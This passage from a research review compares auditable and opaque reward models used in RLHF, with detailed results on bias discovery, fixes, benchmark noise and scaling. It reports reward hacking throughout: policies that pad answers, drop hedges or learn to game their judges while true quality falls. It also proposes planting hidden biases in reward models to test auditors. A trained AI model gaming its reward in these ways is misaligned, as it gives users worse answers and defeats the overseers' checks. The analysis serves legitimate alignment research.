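One prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" The proposed reason for the better answer's higher score was that it addressed the question directly before giving any context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Rewriting the better answer to begin with wings and muscles lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. The proposed reason passed this test, but the first edit made the weaker answer more accurate as well as more direct, because the original had muddled whether cattle have wings.

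Across three reward models and three sizes of explainer, 38–48% of the trained explainer's reasons passed both edits, compared with 35–38% of the reasons GPT-4o wrote without this training and 19–23% of those from an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. About 25% would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random. The trained explainer is clearly better than chance, but more than half of its reasons still fail, even though the test accepts a change of any size.

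The same reasons did much better on an easier test. When a language model was given only the stated reason and the two answers, it identified the reward model's preferred answer 82–92% of the time. But a reason can predict a preference without having caused it. If better answers tend to be both longer and more accurate, "it is longer" will often pick out the winner even if the reward model responds only to accuracy. ARGO's 76% also measures prediction, so a criterion in one of its rubrics may only correlate with what the reward model rewards.

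*RewardExplainer* also provides the best evidence that a lab can fix the flaws it finds. He, Wu and colleagues took cases where the reward model had disagreed with people and looked for reasons that passed both edits. For one reward model, the suspected biases included padding, grand vocabulary and needlessly precise statements of uncertainty. The researchers added these features to rejected answers, checked that the accepted answers were still better, and trained the reward models on a mix of the new pairs and ordinary ones. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary data.

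| Reward model | Reward-hacking test, before | After ordinary data | After targeted data | JudgeBench, before | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, 8 billion parameters | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral, 7 billion | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 70.3 |

Ordinary data alone produced well over half of each improvement. The targeted pairs added 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points, helping least with the newest and strongest model. Scores on JudgeBench, which measures general accuracy, changed by less than two points in either direction. The repairs required few resources. For the two smaller sizes, training the explainer takes about three and a half hours on one graphics processor, and the edits require some further resources. The repaired models are still scalar models, as intended, but the results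 measure only static accuracy and don't show whether a policy would find a new flaw.

### Flaws that only training brings out

The strongest objection to examining a model afterwards is that the explanation may miss a flaw the policy later exploits. An auditor fits the explanation to existing answers, but training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, including answers unlike any in the audit. If a rubric matches three-quarters of the reward model's verdicts on ordinary pairs, the most exploitable flaws may be in the verdicts it doesn't match.

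*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) shows how easily a search could overlook such a flaw. The paper examines an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. One language model proposed possible biases, and others rewrote answers to add or remove each one. The program then kept and varied the biases that the reward model favored and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavored. The search covered 20 kinds of prompt and produced 17 candidate biases, ten of which held up on new prompts.

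The search's oddest discovery was that the reward model often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. The search might never have tested spacing if one sample answer hadn't happened to contain a typo. That led the program to test spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces. The first two lowered the score and the third raised it. In a separate check of previously reported formatting biases, the team found that the model gave higher scores to lists in how-to guides but not in general, a pattern that a single rubric for a whole domain could hide by averaging.

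Finding a flaw isn't enough either, because fixing it can create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama policy on a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for length. With the strongest penalty, average answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, neither changed from its starting level, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues think the policy dropped hedges to shorten its answers, and that the reward model scored the result as confidence. Shorter answers may also leave less room to recall a fact, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy.

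An audit of the reward model alone couldn't have ruled this out. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of audit data can always distinguish a fix that removes a bias from one that shifts it to another feature or overcorrects. This is true even if the auditor knows the real quality of every answer in the set. The reason is that the outcome also depends on the policy. In the standard form of RLHF, training ideally ends with

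new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β),

where β controls how closely the policy must stay to its starting point. Suppose β is 1, a plain answer scores 1 and an overconfident one scores 3. A policy that began by giving the overconfident answer 1% of the time ends up giving it 7% of the time. One that began at 30% ends up at 76%. The reward model and the audit data are identical in both cases, so the audit result is too.

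*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reported a fix that reduced targeted biases without making the rewards worse. When Lamparth and colleagues later used it to select the best of several answers, the results improved with four reward models and got worse with a fifth. They also surveyed 30 studies of ways to remove biases from rewards, and none reported enough to show that its method removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

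Supporters of examining opaque models can reply that auditable designs also leave part of their scores unexplained. The proof applies to any reward given as a single score, including one from a rubric. ArmoRM's verbosity correction removes the link between score and length on one reference dataset, so it can fail in the same way. Four of the ten models in the token search by Christian and colleagues were multi-attribute designs: ArmoRM, URM and two versions of QRM. On a prompt asking for the single greatest thing, person or concept, ArmoRM gave its top score to the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and none of its 19 named objectives makes that an obvious choice.

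This is a good reply to the idea that an auditable design makes outside testing unnecessary. But such designs still have the advantage of breaking down every new score, including those of strange answers that a policy starts to write halfway through training. If ArmoRM's helpfulness rating suddenly soared, an auditor would see it, even if the rating no longer measured helpfulness. A rubric that ARGO had fitted before training might not apply to the strange answers.

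A lab that keeps an opaque model can narrow this gap by repeating the inspection during training, on the policy's own answers. This is practical with *RewardExplainer*, but would probably take a lot of computation with ARGO, which needs a reasoning model to judge many pairs for every candidate rubric. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any fix more directly by using the reward model to select answers or train briefly, with at least two different starting policies. They recommend measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as accuracy. A policy that passes could still have shifted to a feature nobody measured.

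## What a benchmark point is worth in training

Most of the auditable designs in the previous sections score within about three points of a comparable opaque model. Users never see the reward model, so those points matter only if they change the trained chatbot. The evidence so far suggests that slightly less accurate reward models select somewhat worse answers but often train equally good policies by reinforcement learning.

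### Selecting answers and training a policy

Malik and colleagues tested both uses. For best-of-N selection, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets, covering maths, coding, factual questions and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2.

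Researchers used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train the same language model against each of 17 scalar reward models, then averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests. The model averaged 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts to the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
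| The same, but with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2. The lowest-scoring reward model produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one (60.2 against 59.8).

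The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the best of the 17 at selecting answers. In PPO they did worse than every other model with correct labels, and the one that scored 72.9 barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training, so even a small mismatch can do damage.

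In a straight-line fit to the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, each additional benchmark point goes with about a quarter of a point in best-of-16 results. A lab using an auditable model that scored two points lower would therefore lose about half a point when selecting answers. That is only a rough average. One reward model scored 66.7 on the benchmark and 50.0 in best-of-16, while another scored 60.0 and 53.6. The correlation of 0.87 comes from models with very different scores, so it is a poor guide to two models that are a point or two apart. The link can also be much weaker on other benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models serve individual users, reports rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results.

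The PPO result also needs some caution, because it comes from one policy and nine comparable reward models, none of which was auditable. Malik and colleagues also reported only the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any reward hacking that began later.

Still, the mismatch led to a loss of three to six points, far more than any difference in benchmark score among the nine. Malik and colleagues advise labs to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model. The same advice should apply to auditable designs, because a lab that downloaded ArmoRM could lose more from the mismatch than from the transparency.

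### How much of a point is chance

Before asking what a lost point does to a policy, a lab needs to know whether the point is real. If a model gets a share pᵢ of the nᵢ prompts in domain i right, and the prompts are independent, its overall score on RewardBench 2 has

standard error = (1/6) × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + … + p₆(1 − p₆)/n₆).

Malik and colleagues' reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with an overall score of 72.8, is a typical case.

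| Domain | Prompts | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 74.3 | 2.0 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 44.4 | 3.9 |
| Math | 183 | 61.7 | 3.6 |
| Safety | 450 | 89.6 | 1.4 |
| Focus | 495 | 90.7 | 1.3 |
| Ties | 102 | 76.4 | 4.2 |
| Overall | 1,865 | 72.8 | 1.2 |

The three smallest domains hold 24% of the prompts but contribute about 86% of the variance. The figure for Ties is approximate because its score also depends on the gaps between answers.

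If two models' errors were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 1.7 points. But both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so a paired comparison is more precise. Suppose model A gets 30 Factuality prompts right that model B gets wrong, and B gets 20 right that A gets wrong. A then leads by 10 prompts, or 2.1 points, with a standard error of about √50 prompts, or 1.5 points. Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 2.8 points.

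In that example, the two models' results correlate at about 0.7. If they did so in every domain, the standard error of the overall difference would fall from 1.7 points to about 0.95. The table applies both standard errors to the margins between auditable models and their scalar counterparts.

| Auditable model | Lead over the scalar model | In standard errors, unpaired | In standard errors, paired |
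|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| QRM, 27 billion parameters | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| URM | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| QRM, 8 billion | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.1 |

None of these differences reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for treating a difference as real. The paired column is a guess, because a proper paired test needs each model's result on every prompt.

By the same arithmetic, we can't conclude that transparency doesn't lower scores. For the smaller QRM, the results are compatible with anything from a gain of about 0.9 points to a loss of about 2.9. To detect a one-point difference, the benchmark would need roughly 6,700 prompts in the same proportions, and even that would not account for variation between training runs.

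### Why accurate reward models can train worse policies

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that the gaps between the scores also matter in training. Suppose one reward model scores the three answers a policy usually gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both have the same accuracy, but the second provides very little training signal.

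Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to improve a policy by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the rewards across answers the policy is likely to produce. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that bound.

They then trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against six reward models, including an artificial one that ranked every pair correctly but with small gaps between scores. After one pass through the prompts, the policy's improvement correlated at +0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model, which trained the policy more slowly than much less accurate ones did. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, because policies trained on inaccurate reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse through reward hacking.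 In best-of-N selection, only the order of the answers counts, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Low variance could be a particular problem for generative judges. Malik and colleagues found that judges asked to rate answers from 1 to 10 often gave several answers the same rating, and a policy can't learn to prefer one answer over another when their ratings are tied. A lab can check for this before training by having the policy write several answers to each prompt and looking at the spread of the judge's scores.

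Some reward model mistakes even speed up training, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer half the time and the best answer 5% of the time. If the mediocre answer scores 0.8 and the best one scores 1, training mostly reinforces the mediocre answer because it comes up more often, and the policy stalls for a while. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1 would push the policy towards the best answer sooner.

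Shang and colleagues trained four small policies against 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4, and was negative when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model that scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2 improved one Llama policy by 0.24, while a small Gemma model that scores 30.6 improved it by 0.33. A third reward model improved the same policy by 0.22 but made a smaller Llama policy worse by 1.95. A reward model's effect depends too much on the policy for a single leaderboard score to capture it.

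The improvements are in ArmoRM's ratings, not human ratings, so a reward model could look good partly because it scores responses similarly to ArmoRM. The overall pattern was similar when the team used a Skywork or GPT model as the judge.

Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking if every wrong answer scores below the policy's average, because training will move the policy away from those answers. This measure usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary accuracy did, though still not well.

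Accuracy was a better predictor in a study that relied on human votes. Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, had nine reward models choose among 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each one's choices. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. The reward model only selects answers, so the set-up is closer to best-of-N than to PPO. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies in 12,190 votes. The reward models' accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the outcome, with a correlation of up to 0.80.

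The policy trained with ArmoRM ranked fifth of the nine, with a rating of 1189. The best policy, trained with the opaque Athene-RM-70B, got 1216, and the one trained with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model got 1176. ArmoRM was less accurate than that Skywork model on hard prompts, at 60.6% against 62.4%, but in this case it produced the higher-rated policy. However, a 13-point rating lead means winning only about 52% of votes, and the policy trained with Nemotron-4-340B, another multi-attribute model, came last.

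A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. If so, a small drop in average accuracy could do more harm when it comes mostly from one kind of question. The sparse mixture of experts lost accuracy mostly on academic and professional questions.

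### Whether auditable reward models are harder to hack

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, found that higher RewardBench scores didn't necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of chat answers, and that a reward model's vulnerability to hacking mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy improved its results mainly by writing longer answers, whereas answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. If auditable reward models were harder to hack, that benefit could outweigh the loss of a point or two on RewardBench.

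Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tested an inspectable design for this. Their model, BNRM, computes

score = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … ,

where θᵢ is how strongly factor i is present in the answer and Φᵢ is the weight of that factor for all answers. Neither can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. BNRM learns a range of likely values for each, which should make it less confident about patterns with little support in the data. The factors come from ordinary preference pairs, and GPT-5 described the most important ones afterwards. Similar factors, such as one for refusing unsafe requests, reappeared in repeated training runs.

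With the same small Gemma base model and the same 40,000 preference pairs, BNRM scored 72.5 on the first RewardBench and an ordinary scalar model scored 64.5. With 400,000 pairs, the scores were 73.2 and 68.2. BNRM, the more transparent model, therefore led by 8.0 and 5.0 points. But the scalar model is a weak baseline, and InfoRM, an opaque design also meant to resist hacking, came closer, scoring 71.2 and 72.7. When Duan and colleagues applied BNRM to a finished 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and trained it further, the gain was only half a point.

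On test pairs in which the wrong answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12 for BNRM and 0.49 for the scalar model. In a best-of-N test, an independent reward model rated the scalar model's picks lower as selection became stricter, which is a sign of reward hacking. BNRM's picks showed no such decline.

The evidence from trained policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues used BNRM to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with PPO and report an average gain of 12.15 points on eight tests. But the baseline average in their table doesn't match the individual scores, and the gain recalculated from those scores is about 7.5 points. Nearly all of it comes from two tests, one of them TriviaQA, where the score rose from 33% to 72%. The policy is unlikely to have learned that many facts from 20,000 general prompts, so it may have learned to answer in a form that the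 test accepts. On a second policy, the recalculated gain is 0.2 points, and an opaque Skywork model did half a point better than BNRM.

Two human experts also compared answers from the BNRM-trained Llama policy with the original Llama's on 50 prompts. One preferred the trained policy by 26 to 21 and the other by 25 to 10, and the rest were ties. The comparison suggests that training with BNRM helped, but a policy trained with an opaque reward model might have done just as well.

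Nobody caught hacking by reading BNRM's factors. Its resistance to hacking seems to come from ignoring weak patterns, which an opaque model could also learn to do. The results are a good argument for sparse reward models, but they don't show whether an auditor would notice a policy exploiting one.

*IR³* (2026) comes closer to testing detection. The method infers the reward a trained policy seems to be optimising from the policy's behaviour, then uses a sparse autoencoder to break that reward into named features. Its developers tested it on known kinds of reward hacking, including padded answers and needless refusals. Because the method starts from the policy, a lab can use it after training with an opaque reward model, so it doesn't give auditable models an advantage.

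### What a leaderboard encourages

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy gives developers a reason to avoid even a harmless loss of accuracy. In Malik and colleagues' main table, losing one point would move the model in tenth place down to fourteenth. A developer who made a mixture's experts easier to tell apart could drop four places like this and get no credit for the improvement.

Such a ranking also favors developers who train many models and submit the best one. If a developer trains ten equally good reward models, the highest scorer will beat the average of the ten by about one point through luck, assuming the same correlation of 0.7 between models. Malik and colleagues picked the scalar models they reported from about 120, so a team that trained its auditable model only once could trail by a point even if its model were equally good.

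Developers may also overestimate how well the scores predict training results. The abstract of *RewardEval*, a later version of the RewardBench 2 paper, describes the benchmark as "highly correlated with downstream performance". That fits the best-of-N results but not the PPO results. Accuracy also leaves out other useful properties, such as calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) checked whether models on RewardBench 2 were right as often as their own probabilities implied. The more accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but the two rankings did not fully agree.

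A benchmark that also scored inspectability would have to check that a reward model's explanations are true. If it awarded points just for having named parts, developers could add labels without making the model any easier to audit. The benchmark could test the explanations by editing the answers, as in *RewardExplainer*, or by having people predict the model's verdicts with and without the explanations. The test answers should include some from policies trained on that reward model, because reward hacking would appear there.

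A more demanding test would be a contest to find flaws. The organisers could secretly train a known bias into each reward model, such as a preference for answers that cite an invented expert, and give auditors a fixed number of hours to find it. Auditors of opaque models could use tools such as ARGO, so the results would show how much a built-in explanation adds. If the organisers published the detection rate and accuracy separately, each lab could decide how many points of accuracy to give up for a better chance of finding a flaw.

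Checking explanations might also help predict which reward models train good policies. *R-Align* (2026) compared generative judges by their accuracy and by a stricter score that also depends on their reasons. On HelpSteer3, the quality of the policies the judges trained had a correlation of 0.37 with accuracy and 0.95 with the stricter score. Accuracy would probably predict quality better in a more varied group, since these judges' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%. But a lab deciding whether to give up a point or two for an auditable model is choosing within a range just as narrow.

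## Whether the cost falls as models grow

Most of the comparisons so far used reward models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and large AI companies can train much bigger ones. A lab with a big budget could reasonably ignore a two-point loss at 3 billion parameters if the loss disappears at 100 billion. The alignment tax followed the same pattern in Askell and colleagues' experiment and nearly disappeared in large language models.

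The transparency tax may not do the same. A bigger network has more capacity to satisfy an extra constraint, such as keeping its experts distinct. But it may also detect more aspects of an answer, and a reward model limited to 19 named qualities or 192 active features would then leave more of them out.

### What a proper test would need

To settle the question, researchers would have to take one family of language models at several sizes and, at each size, train an auditable and an opaque reward model on the same data. They would measure each reward model's accuracy and then train a policy with it, because accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well the policy will perform.

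They would also need many test questions. By the rough estimate in the previous section, the gap between two models on RewardBench 2 has a standard error of about 0.95 points. The change in that gap from one model size to another has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so even a drop in the gap from two points to zero could be due to chance.

A comparison across model sizes would need the same mix of questions at each size, because the mix can affect the gap. In *RLBFF*, an 8-billion-parameter model that applies a stated principle beat the matched Bradley–Terry model by 7.1 points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench but lost by 2.7 points on the easy ones.

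Nobody appears to have published the whole test, but a few studies cover parts of it.

### SARM and the sparse mixture

SARM, which scores answers using features from a sparse autoencoder, performs better at larger sizes. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* reports RewardBench 2 results for three sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Built from | Overall | Factuality | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
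| SARM-2B | 2.0 billion | 3B Llama | 62.5 | 55.6 | 82.4 | 56.0 |
| SARM-3B | 2.7 billion | 3B Llama | 64.2 | 58.6 | 86.3 | 55.6 |
| SARM-4B | 4.3 billion | 8B Llama | 73.6 | 68.5 | 96.0 | 79.6 |

Opaque reward models usually improve with size too, so these scores can't show whether the gap (the opaque model's score minus SARM's) shrinks as models grow. If opaque versions of the smallest and largest SARM had scored 66 and 72, the gap would have fallen from 3.5 points to −1.6, but if they had scored 60 and 74, it would have risen from −2.5 to 0.4. The comparison includes only one opaque model of similar design, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and no smaller counterpart to it. Most of SARM's improvement came with the switch to a larger base model, and over 40% of that jump came from Ties, the smallest domain.

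The sparse mixture of experts can be compared with opaque counterparts at two sizes. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on preference-700K with an 8-billion-parameter base. The table includes Shen and colleagues' original mixture, MiCRo, which encourages the router to use all its experts evenly.

| Accuracy on preference-700K | 3B base | 8B base |
|---|---|---|
| Single head | 83.52 | 82.02 |
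| Ordinary mixture | 84.82 | 82.56 |
| MiCRo | 84.68 | 83.02 |
| Sparse mixture | 83.78 | 82.64 |
| Tax against the ordinary mixture | 1.04 | −0.08 |
| Tax against MiCRo | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Tax against the single head | −0.26 | −0.62 |

All three gaps moved in the sparse mixture's favour. The match between the experts' descriptions and their routing also improved slightly, from 0.38 to 0.41, so the experts didn't become harder to interpret. These results are the best evidence that an auditable reward model loses less accuracy at a larger size.

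This evidence is still weak. The test set has 5,000 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, and the three gaps aren't independent because they all use the sparse mixture's score. The two base models also differ in family and training as well as size, since the smaller is a Llama reward model and the larger is a Qwen3 reward model from Skywork. Every model in the table scored lower on the larger base, which suggests the change of family mattered at least as much as the extra parameters.

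The benefit meant to offset this loss also shrank. After adapting to new preferences, the sparse mixture led the ordinary one by 18.6 points on the 3-billion-parameter base and by 14.3 points on the larger one.

### Reasoning judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) came closest to the full test in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that only answer "A" or "B", at five model sizes, and trained policies with both kinds. The task was creative writing, and all the models came from the Qwen3 family.

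1. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter judge, called Gold, on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. Gold gives a verdict without reasons. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
2. Gold labelled about 21,800 more pairs of stories. The team used these labels to train judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, in a reasoning version and an answer-only version.
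3. Each judge then trained a policy by online DPO. At every step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts and the judge compared them in both orders. Training dropped the pairs on which the judge's two verdicts cancelled out, and made the preferred stories in the remaining pairs more likely.
4. Every ten steps, the team saved a sample of the policy's stories. Gold compared stories from different policies and stages of training, and the team turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

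If one policy leads another by d rating points, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of comparisons.

On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often than the answer-only judges did at every size, so the transparency tax measured by static accuracy was negative. In policy training, however, the answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings.

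| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead at peak | 95% interval | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

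The lead is largest at the largest size tested, whether the judge or the policy grows. With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, the lead rises and falls before peaking with the largest judge. With the judge fixed at 4 billion, it rises with each larger policy, from −35 to +113, +135 and +302. Averaging each policy's five best snapshots, which reduces the influence of a single lucky one, gives smaller leads at the largest sizes but much the same pattern.

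Raychev and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the peak ratings against the logarithm of model size. On these lines, each doubling of the judge's size raises the peak rating by 145 points for answer-only judges and 113 for reasoning judges. Each doubling of the policy's size raises it by 186 points with answer-only judges and 113 with reasoning judges. The number of points lost by using a reasoning judge therefore grows by about 31 with each doubling of the judge and 73 with each doubling of the policy. But the fit has six coefficients for only 16 policies, so extending the lines to much larger models would be unwise.

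Bigger reasoning judges usually trained better policies. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1507 when trained with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, slightly above the 1488 it reached with the 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge. In Leike's terms, a lab could recover the loss at 4 billion parameters by doubling the size of the judge, on top of the extra compute for reasoning. This no longer worked at the largest size, 14 billion parameters, where training with the reasoning judge reached only 1451, compared with 1719 for the answer-only judge.

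### Why larger policies may do worse with a reasoning judge

Larger policies may find a reasoning judge's weaknesses sooner, which could explain the growing gap. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies got their best ratings near the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 of 460, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130.

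After the peak, a policy's ratings from its own judge could keep rising while its ratings from Gold fell. In a separate comparison with its own rating scale, a policy's rating from its reasoning judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from Gold fell from 803 to 501. By the last step, it was behind a policy whose reasoning judge had not been trained for the task.

Across the eight settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, while those trained with answer-only judges lost 60. The average lead of the answer-only judges therefore grew from 126 points at the peak to nearly 200 by the end. A lab that couldn't tell when to stop training would face the larger gap.

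More accurate judges didn't always train better policies either. The team saved one reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 trained a better policy than the version from step 300, even though it agreed with Gold on fewer of the fixed pairs (79.2% versus 82.3%). Raychev and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a judge may learn reasoning that gives the right verdict on human-written stories but fails on the unusual stories a policy starts to write.

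### How much depends on the reference judge

All the ratings in the table come from Gold, which is itself an answer-only Qwen3 judge. If Gold shares some bias with the smaller answer-only judges, policies trained with those judges would get high ratings for exploiting the bias. The winning stories give some reason to suspect this. When both the policy and the answer-only judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak had the same opening line.

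The team also asked a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to compare stories from the policies' peaks. Policies trained with answer-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons: 17 of 40 when the judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, and it does leave open which policies write better stories. But Gold's ratings imply about 60 wins, which is above the second judge's 95% interval, whose upper end is about 50. Much of the lead therefore seems to depend on using Gold as the reference. The second judge also favoured the answer-only policies more when the judges used in training were larger, although eight extra wins out of 40 could be chance.

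The comparison isn't fully matched either, because the answer-only judges learned by imitating Gold's verdicts while the reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning (GRPO). The worse policies could result from that training method instead of the reasoning. Each setting also had only one training run of each kind, and the intervals in the table don't include variation between runs. Creative writing may be a hard case for reasoning, since a judge can't work out which story is better the way it can check a calculation.

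Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the opposite ranking on a broad mix of instructions. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They trained answer-only judges with up to 14 billion parameters, and every policy trained with one of them ended up severely reward hacking. A larger judge led to a higher peak and delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters got high ratings from the reference judge, but they did so by learning to game it, so the result isn't evidence that reasoning judges train better chatbots.

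Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. When they skipped that stage and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues had, the advantage disappeared. The 4-billion-parameter judge lost its advantage even though its agreement with the reference judge barely fell, from 85.9 to 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The training recipe seems to matter a great deal, so a lab shouldn't assume that either ranking will hold for its own judges.

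In both studies, the winning judges were also the same type as the reference. An answer-only reference favoured policies from answer-only judges, and a reasoning reference favoured policies from judges that had copied its reasoning. Having people rate the policies' answers at each model size would remove this problem but be expensive.

There was no sign that reasoning would stop needing extra computing. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train a policy and another 32 to run its reasoning judge. Shorter reasoning would take less computation, but an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43 tokens per verdict agreed with the reference much less than one that wrote about 980 (79.9 against 89.3), and the policies trained with it were worse. The team didn't train reasoning judges above 8 billion parameters because of the expense, which helps explain why there is so little evidence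 about larger ones.

### Sparse autoencoders in larger models

A reward model like SARM can use only the information that its sparse autoencoder preserves. To measure what an autoencoder loses, researchers can replace the activity at one layer of an ordinary language model with the autoencoder's reconstruction and check how much worse the model predicts the next token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this loss for several model families. The last column converts this loss into the average fall in the probability the model gives the correct token.

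| Model | Parameters | Added loss (nats) | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 0.176 | 16% |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.159 | 15% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.108 | 10% |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.238 | 21% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.089 | 8% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.080 | 8% |

In the Pythia family, the loss shrinks as models grow to 1.4 billion parameters, then more than doubles beyond that size. In Gemma 2, it hardly changes with size. Some of the loss comes from a fixable design flaw. Letting the strongest direction of activity bypass the autoencoder cut the added loss by 44% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, but only by 11% on the largest Pythia.

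How much performance an autoencoder preserves also depends on the layer, which makes it hard to compare models of different sizes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the autoencoders preserved most of the performance in the first two layers, did much worse in the next few, and gradually recovered after that. Allowing more active features generally preserved more performance, but it also gives an auditor more to read. The team covered every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter one, noting that full sets for large models take a lot of computing. Those nine layers don't reach the middle of the network, where SARM reads its features.

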